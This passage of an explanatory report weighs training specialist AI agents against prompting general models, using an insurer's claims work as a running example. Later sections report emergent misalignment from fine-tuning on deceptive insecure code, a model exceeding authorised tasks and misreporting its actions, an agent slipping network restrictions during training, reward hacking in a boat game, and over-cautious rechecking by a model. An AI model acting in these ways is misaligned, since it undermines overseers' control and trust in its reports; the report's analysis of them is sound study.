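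Training on Sokoban didn't help with FrozenLake either, a different kind of puzzle in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The agent that Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained on Sokoban succeeded in 15.9% of attempts at FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%. A developer can't judge from appearances which tasks will help each other. These two games look similar because both use small grids and the same four directions, but the rules that matter are different.

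### What more varied training adds

Most experiments so far trained a model on a few environments or tested it in a game it had already been trained on, so they are a weak test of the claim that training on a much greater variety of environments would produce general skill. Some larger studies do test this claim, mostly with games.

For *Game2Player* (2026), an AI agent converted web games into training environments while other agents attempted them. Luo and colleagues report that this produced 568 environments and 307 hours of play, and that training on this data raised the score of a model with 9 billion weights from 30.0% to 53.1% on an independent test of game playing. In one held-out platform game, a model with 4 billion weights got 12.3% of the way through before training and 92.5% after. The game depends on how long the player holds down each key, and the trained model set a duration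 for 47% of its key presses, compared with 1% before. In a bowling game, it destroyed 39 of 40 bricks, up from two. These are selected examples, but they clearly show that the model had learned how to use a keyboard in a game.

Luo and colleagues summarise a study of 120 training configurations. Early in training, the models mainly learned to use the controls, which helped in many different game worlds. Later gains came from knowledge of particular worlds and carried over only to related ones. More varied data improved performance in related worlds but gave limited gains in distant ones.

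Training on a wider variety of tasks can also help a model adapt to new ones faster, even if it gains little immediate skill at them. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) trained models to predict the next screen in up to 20 games, then tested them on five new ones. None predicted more than 3% of screens exactly. After further training on 1,000 steps of human play in the new games, accuracy rose to 26.8% for a model first trained on two games and 35.3% for one first trained on 20. Starting with 20 games and two recordings of each also led to higher accuracy than starting with four games and all their recordings (34.0% against 29.2%), though the amount of data was similar. The study used one training run for each model, and predicting a screen is not the same as choosing a good action. The pattern resembles the Toyota robot results, in which broad pretraining helped most after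 fine-tuning on the new task.

Varied tasks are hard to obtain. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes adding new worlds, such as another software project or app, from adding new structures within the worlds a developer already has. The researchers were limited in how many real worlds they could add by supply rather than budget. Adding only new structures still improved results on projects and apps outside the training data. An insurer with only one claims system to train on could do the same by varying the order of steps, which documents are missing and the exceptions.

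Training on more varied tasks may also have a drawback. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varied the number of room layouts, objects and task structures while keeping the amount of training fixed. Greater variety helped agents with new combinations but made it harder for them to keep learning from a sequence of new tasks.

On this evidence, the reply to Patel is partly right. Varied training produces some general skills, but the best-documented ones are using an interface, searching and timing actions. Patel was more concerned with knowledge of a particular company or laboratory, and these studies give little reason to expect such knowledge to transfer. The studies also used small models. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that the largest models generalise better, although outsiders don't know which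 games OpenAI trained it on.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task changes weights that also store a model's other abilities. The resulting loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting. It is a problem, for example, for an insurer that wants one model to settle claims, write letters and answer questions from staff.

Xi and colleagues measured forgetting by training the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The average score in the first environment fell by only 2 points. WebShop performance barely changed, going from 86.5 to 86.3 after training on TextCraft. But TextCraft performance fell whichever environment came second, and training on SearchQA reduced it from 80.9 to 71.6.

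Training in one environment gave no reliable advantage when the model later trained fully in another. The model with earlier training outscored a model trained only in the second environment in just 5 of the 20 pairs, and its average was about 2 points lower, although the researchers conclude that it performed as well or better. Training in all five environments in turn did about as well as training on a mix of their tasks, but ALFWorld and SearchQA skills faded more noticeably over this longer sequence.

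All of these models were trained with RL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on recorded answers. They trained a 3B Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. Because they trained dozens of models with different settings, they could compare the two methods at the same level of performance on the new task. RL left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them considerably, most sharply after training on mathematics.

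Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose the insurer's model should approve a claim, and the words "pay" and "approve" are equally acceptable. Before training, it answers "pay" with probability 0.5, "approve" with 0.1 and "refuse" with 0.4. RL rewards both correct words. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the balance between the right ones, the new probabilities are 0.83, 0.17 and 0. The distance from the old model $p$ to the new one $q$, measured with the formula from DeepSeek's on-policy distillation, is

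$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.83\log\frac{0.83}{0.5} + 0.17\log\frac{0.17}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

No other model that always answers correctly is closer to the original. Now suppose the adjusters in the archive always wrote "approve." Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards that word alone, and the distance becomes $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed much more. In a real model, such changes can disturb other abilities.

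Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of distance, measured only on the new task, was a good predictor of forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor. (The best predictor measured the distance in the opposite direction, from the new model to the old, but the two gave similar results in the image experiment.)

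The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from penalising wrong answers, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do, and found that it didn't. Training the model only on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while using other models' wrong answers as negative examples caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So RL protects old skills mainly because the model learns from its own outputs, and supervised training can also protect them with the right examples.

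Instead of training on the adjusters' words, the insurer could have the model write several assessments of each old claim, keep those that reach the recorded decision, train on them and repeat. Like RL, this requires a model that already gets some claims right. The evidence comes from models of moderate size, and the researchers don't know why moving further from the original model on one task damages performance on others. Learning from its own outputs also doesn't always protect a model, as the losses in TextCraft show.

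### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model forget abilities, but it can also introduce behaviour that nobody trained for. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

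The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. Because the researchers chose the questions, 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Two control experiments help to identify the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce them. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not give them when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. The answers apparently depended on the context, in which an assistant deceives someone who trusts it. One interpretation is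 that the model learned to act like a malicious assistant, because that was a simple way to predict the examples, and then behaved like one elsewhere.

An insurer's archive might contain examples of this kind, such as adjusters misleading customers about their rights. Fine-tuning on them could change how the model behaves outside claims work. We can't infer the size of that effect from an experiment on code, but the insurer would have good reason to test the model on questions unrelated to claims before and after training, because a test of claims accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the change.

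### How far to expect training to carry

A developer can reasonably expect most of the benefit of training on a task to carry over to a harder version with the same rules and tools, unless the jump in difficulty is very large. For example, an insurer could train an agent on ordinary motor claims and expect it to do better on complicated ones.

Training on one task can substantially improve performance on related tasks, but the gains depend on what the tasks share. An insurer's motor and travel claims may involve the same software and similar documents but different exclusions. Training on motor claims would probably teach a model to find the right clause in a travel contract, but not how the insurer interprets it. The insurer should check this by testing the model on travel claims kept out of training.

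When an agent trained on one family of tasks, such as claims, is used for another, such as marketing, the best forecast is a small average gain with a real chance of a loss. A developer who needs good performance on the new tasks should plan to train on them or choose a stronger general model. Patel's argument is most convincing when the tasks differ this much, because even a large improvement on the practised task is then poor evidence of improvement elsewhere.

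## Why a general model is hard to aim at one task

A stronger general model is useful only if the developer can get it to use its ability on the task. For example, a better harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and language models without a harness made almost no progress in Pokémon. *Aiming* a model means getting it to apply its ability to one chosen task and stay within that task.

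Jang, who argued for training a model broadly and then asking it for what you want, raised this problem in a second essay, *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021). The essay describes a robot that put a bottle in a tray on request, although it had never trained on that task or seen the two objects together. But Jang also asked how much is "too much to ask for", and he had no general way to predict which requests would work.

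### Prompting as inference about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats a prompt as evidence about which task the user means. The paper assumes that every pretraining document follows a hidden "concept", such as the usual structure of a short biography, and that a model has to infer this concept to predict the rest of the document. The model infers a concept from a prompt in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples point to biographies and to nationality in particular.

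With $\theta$ for the concept, the model's answer is an average over everything the user might mean:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose an insurer wants a model to settle claims like an expert adjuster, and the model considers only two concepts, "answer as an expert" and "answer as a typical adjuster". The expert concept starts with a probability of 0.1. The insurer puts settled claims in the prompt, and each is three times likelier under the expert concept. After $n$ examples, the odds are

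$$\frac{P(\text{expert})}{P(\text{typical})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 3^n.$$

Four examples bring the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and six bring them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If experts decide a difficult type of claim correctly 95% of the time and typical adjusters 60%, the model would be right 63.5% of the time with no examples and 91.5% with four. Its weights are the same in both cases, so much of its ability goes unused without the examples.

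Xie and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical setting, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. This requires each example to give enough evidence about the task to outweigh the confusion caused by putting unrelated examples side by side, which ordinary text rarely does. Longer examples give more evidence, so full claims with the adjuster's reasoning should work better than one-line summaries.

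The proof also assumes that the right concept was in the pretraining data. Xie and colleagues tested this with small models trained on artificial text that followed five concepts. The models couldn't learn from examples of a new concept, which fits Dalla Riva's result that no prompt can make a model draw a distinction that its weights don't contain. Reordering the same four examples, which shouldn't matter, also changed their accuracy by 10% to 40%, and in some settings the models did worse with a few examples than with none.

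The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with first interpreting prompting this way. Others dispute it. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes an argument that language models break a rule that any consistent Bayesian learner must follow when the order of the data doesn't matter. The worked example therefore simplifies how prompts work, and it can't be used to calculate how many examples a real model needs.

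### From one answer to 500 steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, even if it is 99% likely to do the right thing at each step. Suppose that a run has 500 independent steps, that the chance of getting each one right equals the probability the expert concept reached in the example, and that a single mistake ruins the run.

| Examples in the prompt | Each step goes right | All 500 steps go right |
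|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | practically 0% |
| 6 | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 99.86% | 50% |

Two more examples raise the success rate from 0.2% to 50%, so small differences in aim can greatly affect success on long tasks. But the assumptions behind these figures don't hold for real agents.

One assumption behind the table is that the steps are independent. But a model reads the same instructions at every step, so it may well interpret them the same way throughout. If it did, six examples would give it a 98.8% chance of acting as an expert for the whole run. Mistakes also depend on the situation. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast models, most of which choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In 141 situations, all 14 of the competent models chose wrongly despite answering every question about the facts correctly. The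 researchers would have expected none if the errors had been random. A long task made of familiar steps could therefore go much better than the table suggests, while one with a single difficult step might fail every time.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. Li and colleagues replayed the wrong choices in three simulators. In two of them, between 77% and 90% of those choices added at most one step, compared with between 42% and 56% in the third. With six examples, the agent in the table makes about six mistakes in 500 steps. If nine out of ten mistakes were harmless, it would succeed 54% of the time. An insurance agent can redraft a letter, but it may be unable to get back a payment.

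A third assumption is that the evidence about the task stays the same, but each action becomes part of the input for the next step. If Xie and colleagues are right, good early work should make the expert concept more likely, and a careless mistake should make further careless work more likely. Mistakes could therefore compound faster than the table shows.

### Typical work instead of the best

Most of what people write about any job is of middling quality. A model that has learned to predict such text is therefore likely to produce middling work when a request doesn't specify how good the work should be, even if the model could do better.

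Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a related weakness in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models played a game with ten buttons that gave different average rewards. The researchers wrote histories of earlier play in which one button appeared up to 100 times, then asked the models for their next choice. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time.

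Schmied and colleagues attribute this bias to pretraining, because models trained to imitate tend to repeat what they see. However, the small model copied a pattern in its prompt, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that models imitate typical work from their training data. Still, if an insurer puts twenty routine approvals in a small model's prompt, the model might approve the next claim only because the earlier ones were approved.

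The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided copying, but it settled too early on the best button it had tried. Over 50 turns, it tried only about 65% of the buttons.

### Habits from earlier training

AI companies train general models to behave in ways that suit most users, but these habits can be wrong for a particular job. Li and colleagues saw a possible case in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model included for comparison, was the most accurate model elsewhere, but its 70.9% accuracy here was lower than that of several faster models. In 16.7% of the cases where it should have used a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, it replied to the customer instead. Four of the faster models did this in 2.8% to 7.0% of such cases. GPT-6.1 Sol also rechecked information unnecessarily, and these two kinds of caution accounted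 for 80% of its customer service errors.

Training could plausibly have caused this caution, but the researchers didn't trace its source. The caution also helped GPT-6.1 Sol recognise when a reply was the correct step, which it did better than the same four models.

A model's existing habits can also interfere with new instructions. When Li and colleagues edited the rules in their prompts, models acted on the change in only 22% to 72% of the cases where they had read it correctly. For example, a model could correctly report that an insurer now accepts repairs to damaged tyre sidewalls and still recommend a new tyre. Old habits may explain part of this failure, and difficulty applying any rule to a long record may explain the rest.

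### Knowledge that the model doesn't use

Researchers call this kind of failure the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured it by asking the largest Gemma 2 model to use a standard method for the button game, called UCB. For each button $a$, the method calculates

$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, $t$ is the number of turns and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried buttons. The player should press the button with the highest total. The model identified that button correctly 87% of the time. Even when it did, it more often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) than the one it had just identified (21%).

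*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated a version of this test with three options and smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B acted on 41.6% of its correct calculations, while a model trained to read scientific papers acted on 50.3%. But both calculated correctly in fewer than a fifth of cases, so wrong calculations were a bigger problem than failing to act on correct ones.

Li and colleagues separated the two problems more carefully. They wrote 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. In one version, the models received only the facts. In a second, they received a full record of events and had to extract the facts from it. A third version added the model's own earlier answers about the facts to the record. In a fourth, a program applied the rules to those answers. The table gives the percentage of correct actions and includes results for JEV, a commercial model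 built for fast decisions.

| Model | Facts alone | Full record | Record plus its own answers | Program applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 100 | 79.1 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.4 | 79.7 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 92.8 | 93.1 | |

JEV and Qwen could read the facts and apply the rules, but they often failed to do both at once. JEV most often went wrong by applying a rule that fitted the facts while overlooking an earlier rule that also fitted. Not every model has this weakness, since Gemma-4-31B scored 99.1% from the full record. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, mostly failed by misreading a fact, so its own answers didn't help. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found, in a simple grid world, that reasoning narrows the gap between what a model has represented and what it does.

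If the rules are explicit, a developer can avoid much of this problem by having the model answer narrow questions and ordinary code make the decision. For the 24,000-yuan medical claim, the model could determine whether the patient had an accident and which costs the contract excludes, and code could calculate the 7,000-yuan payment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, similarly recommends having the model write an algorithm and a separate program run it.

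This works less well when nobody has written down how to decide. In 644 situations from simulated household tasks, JEV's accuracy rose by 5.3 points when it was given the relevant facts, but by 16.3 points when it was given the next sub-goal, such as finding a cup or taking it to the sink. JEV could identify the sub-goal only 66.8% of the time. So some failures that look like unused knowledge come from a lack of skill, and better instructions would help only if their author already knew the next step.

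Task training can also reduce the gap. After Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model with RL on the button game, it tried more of the buttons and copied frequent choices less often. But a simple harness rule that made the agent try every button once helped more than any other way of encouraging exploration they tested. With this rule and no training, the largest model came close to the standard method's results.

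### What the user never thought to say

People leave a lot unsaid when they give instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists consider this a common feature of human language. An experienced insurance adjuster may know that the company calls bereaved customers instead of emailing them, but never think to put that in a prompt.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. But prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to produce worse results after the model or wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. An insurer's agent could therefore follow an unwritten rule for months, then stop when the supplier updates the model.

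Yang and colleagues found that stating all the requirements didn't consistently help, because models can follow only so many instructions and some requirements conflict. Extra text can also distract the model. In Li and colleagues' test with the ordered rules, adding irrelevant facts to the record lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 79.7% to 70.5%.

An archive of settled claims has an advantage here because it contains the results of rules that nobody wrote down. A model fine-tuned on it can learn that the company treats certain claims differently, even if nobody explains why. It will also learn practices that the company would rather drop.

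### Training a model to follow instructions

GPT-3 was hard to aim at one task because it had learned only to continue text. When asked for a summary, it might write more requests for summaries, since a document could plausibly continue that way. In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a set of models it had trained to follow instructions. People first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make answers with a high predicted ranking more likely.

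Human judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model contained no more knowledge than GPT-3, so the result suggests that much of GPT-3's ability went unused. The judges were comparing general helpfulness, so their preference doesn't show that the smaller model was better at difficult specialist work.

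Fine-tuning and RL worked well for InstructGPT, but they trained it to follow instructions in general, so users could then direct it to many tasks by prompting. Today's general models have had similar training, which makes them much easier to direct to a particular task than GPT-3 was.

### GEPA: improving the prompt automatically

A developer who has a way to score answers can use it to train the weights or to improve the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared the two. Their method, GEPA, leaves the weights fixed and repeats these steps:

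1. It picks one of the prompts found so far and runs the system on a few training examples.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of unmet criteria.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set.

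GEPA keeps every prompt that scores highest on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. When choosing which prompt to revise, it favors those that score highest on many examples. In tests on four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, because the search got stuck on one idea.

In a comparison on Qwen3 8B, the RL method GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100.

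| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (using another model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
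| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's advantage comes from the two tasks that involve searching for documents. The original prompt for one step in HotpotQA was only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. In an example written for GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA expanded this into a page of advice. According to the new prompt, the first search had already used the original question, so the second should look for what was missing. If the summary gave the population of one parish and the question was about the whole region, the query should name the region. The model could already follow this strategy, but the original prompt didn't include it.

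GRPO won on AIME, perhaps because the model needs better reasoning there more than better instructions. Its six-point lead is about two of the test's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. GEPA also had an advantage throughout the comparison, because it receives written feedback and GRPO receives only a score. That advantage is real when such feedback exists, but it prevents the experiment from isolating the effect of changing a prompt instead of weights. The experiment also tested only one small model, which RL at a larger scale might have improved much more.

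Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked well on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An insurer that changes models could therefore keep much of its work on prompts, although it should test them again. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts lowered Qwen's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2. GEPA can also run in reverse to find harmful additions to a prompt. It found a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of writing its answer.

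GEPA needs scored examples of the task, just as RL does, so it resembles task training more than ordinary prompting. It can find an unstated requirement only if the score or feedback reflects it. If nobody scores how the insurer contacts bereaved customers, nothing would lead GEPA to add a rule about it.

### Examples in the prompt or in the weights

An insurer with a large set of documents could put them in the prompt or fine-tune a model on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested what Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from the same invented information supplied each way.

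One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training sentences always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model instead chose the names of other celebrities, which had come after descriptions in its training sentences.

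An insurer could have the same problem if it fine-tuned a model on the sentence "The Silver plan replaced the Basic plan". The model might be able to say what Silver replaced but not which plan replaced Basic.

Prompting also did better on simple logical deductions and, by a smaller margin, on a larger set of 2,200 documents about invented categories and their properties. After fine-tuning, the model got some reversals right in the larger set, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. Neither method did well when the documents gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

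The researchers then combined the methods. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This made fine-tuning about as good as prompting in the celebrity test and better in many of the other tests. The insurer could likewise have a model turn the contracts into thousands of explicit statements before training.

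Lampinen and colleagues tested one model family from 2024, mostly with nonsense words, so the size of the advantage may differ for current models and real contracts. They also measured whether a model could infer facts, which is easier than acting on them. When Li and colleagues gave 2026 models the correct answers to factual questions about real agent tasks, accuracy rose by only 2.9 to 7.1 points for most of the fast models. Prompting is a good way to give a model new information, but a lack of information may not be why it makes bad decisions.

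### Keeping to the task: GPT-6.1 Astra

An agent can use its full ability on a task and still do things the user never allowed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for complex work in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

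The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. The press accounts don't include failure rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was, but OpenAI considered it serious enough to give up a planned release.

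Some conflict between persistence and restraint is unavoidable when permission is unclear. Suppose that asking the user costs $d$ in delay, and that an unauthorised action costs $C$. If the agent thinks it has permission with probability $p$, it should go ahead only when

$$(1 - p)\,C < d.$$

If each question the agent asks costs the insurer 10 yuan of staff time, and sending medical records to the wrong company costs 100,000 yuan, the agent should be at least 99.99% sure before it sends them. Saving a draft letter in the wrong folder costs 20 yuan to fix, so being 50% sure is enough. A model with one general level of caution will ask too often or too rarely in one of these cases. In Li and colleagues' customer-service test, GPT-6.1 Sol asked or rechecked too often, while GPT-6.1 Astra asked too rarely in OpenAI's tests.

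Instructions also do little to stop an agent from doing what they forbid if it is technically able to do it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September with a different OpenAI model. OpenAI meant the agent to work offline during training, but it got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

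### Whether a specialist avoids the problem

Some specialists can't exceed their scope in this way. AlphaZero's chess network can output only chess moves, so it can't contact anyone. But it is safe because its actions are limited, and a developer can limit a general model's actions too. The models that Li and colleagues tested could choose only from a list, and an insurer could allow a general model only to approve, refuse or refer a claim. Such an agent can't, however, deal with anything the list leaves out.

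A specialist limited to permitted actions can still use them in ways its developer didn't want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players usually do. Rewarding a claims specialist for low payouts carries the same risk.

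GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour may have a similar cause. If RL rewards an agent for completing tasks and rarely penalises it for crossing a limit, the agent can learn to cross limits. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the problem is badly chosen rewards, which can affect both routes. But a general agent with internet access and many tools has far more ways to exploit such rewards than an agent steering a boat in a video game.

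General models have one advantage in keeping to a task because a user can state a new limit in words. An insurer can tell a general agent not to contact hospitals during a legal dispute, and the agent will usually understand. A specialist that takes no instructions would need new training or a change to its software. A fine-tuned language model can still read instructions, but narrow training can worsen its behaviour in other areas, as the experiments on emergent misalignment found.

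The insurer should enforce its most important limits outside the model, whichever approach it chooses. A separate program can cap payments, block messages to outside companies and record every action, so staff don't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. The program can't judge whether a refusal was fair, so people would still need to review a sample of the agent's decisions.

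## Cost, speed and how long a specialist stays ahead

If a trained agent and a prompted one both settle an insurer's claims well enough, the insurer has to compare their costs. Training costs money up front but usually makes each claim cheaper to process. A general model costs little to start using, but the insurer pays the supplier's price on every claim. That price may fall soon after the insurer has paid for training, which would reduce the savings from training.

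### A break-even calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. A specialist costs 200,000 dollars to build and 0.02 dollars a task to run. A general model costs 0.22 dollars a task, and the insurer has 100,000 tasks a month. The specialist saves 0.20 dollars on each task, or 20,000 dollars a month, so at constant prices it pays for itself in 10 months.

Now suppose that the general model's price halves every six months, while the specialist's running cost stays the same.

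| Half-year | General model, per task | Saving per task | Saving on 600,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.22 | $0.20 | $120,000 |
| Second | $0.11 | $0.09 | $54,000 |
| Third | $0.055 | $0.035 | $21,000 |
| Fourth | $0.0275 | $0.0075 | $4,500 |

The savings add up to 199,500 dollars. In the fifth half-year the general model costs less than the specialist, so the insurer never recovers the last 500 dollars.

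Because the gap is so small, the other assumptions matter a lot. If better hardware also halved the specialist's running cost every six months, the specialist would pay for itself after 16 months. If the insurer had to spend 5,000 dollars a month on testing and retraining, this upkeep would exceed the savings from the third half-year on, with 86,000 dollars still to recover.

The price could also fall smoothly instead of in steps. Let $g$ be the general model's starting price per task, $s$ the specialist's running cost, $N$ the number of tasks a month and $h$ the number of months in which the general model's price halves. The most that the specialist can ever save is

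$$N\left[\frac{h}{\ln 2}(g - s) - s\,h\log_2\frac{g}{s}\right].$$

The first term is what the insurer would have paid for the general model until the two prices met, and the second is what the specialist costs to run over the same months. With the figures above, the result is about $132,000. The next table uses smooth declines and varies the volume.

| Fall in the general model's price | Payback at 100,000 tasks a month | Payback at 300,000 tasks a month | Monthly tasks needed to break even at all |
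|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 3.3 months | any number |
| 40% a year | 14 months | 3.6 months | 56,000 |
| Half every year | 16 months | 3.7 months | 76,000 |
| Half every six months | never | 4.4 months | 152,000 |
| Nine tenths every year | never | 6.1 months | 252,000 |

An insurer with 300,000 tasks a month recovers the cost of building the specialist within about six months in every row, so it can build without a good forecast of prices. At 100,000 tasks a month, the decision depends on the forecast.

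Mistakes can matter more than the price of either model. If a wrong decision costs the insurer 20 dollars on average, and the specialist makes one fewer per 100 tasks, it saves the insurer another 0.20 dollars per task, which doubles its initial advantage. The general model would have to become more accurate, not just cheaper, to remove that extra saving.

The price of a general model also depends heavily on which one the insurer chooses. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that, among data analysis agents with the simplest setup, GPT-6 Astra cost 8.46 dollars a task and a GLM model cost 0.055 dollars, about 150 times less. Adding orchestration, in which several agents divide the work, multiplied the average cost by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models. Costs are hard to predict even for one model. In coding, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that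 token use varied widely across problems and repeated runs, and that using more tokens did not lead to higher success rates. An insurer would need to run a sample of its own claims to get a figure as definite as 0.22.

### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

Halving every six months means falling to a quarter each year. Several recent estimates for a fixed level of performance are faster, but they measure different things.

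In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the annual fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group of models to 31-fold for the highest.

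These rates are slower than most of the range in an earlier estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the price per token at a fixed score fell 9- to 900-fold a year. The two estimates cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues also point out that newer reasoning models use more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold and a model uses three times as many tokens, the price of the finished task falls only 3.3-fold.

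Token use can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold even though each token must have cost nearly three times as much, so a buyer who compared only token prices would have chosen the model that cost more overall.

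A later Epoch AI report, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also counts the tokens each answer takes. They estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. In one of their examples, a GPQA Diamond score that cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in early 2025 cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

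Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by 66% a quarter when that level was new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Even at the slower rate, costs fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, so on this evidence the break-even example slightly favors the specialist.

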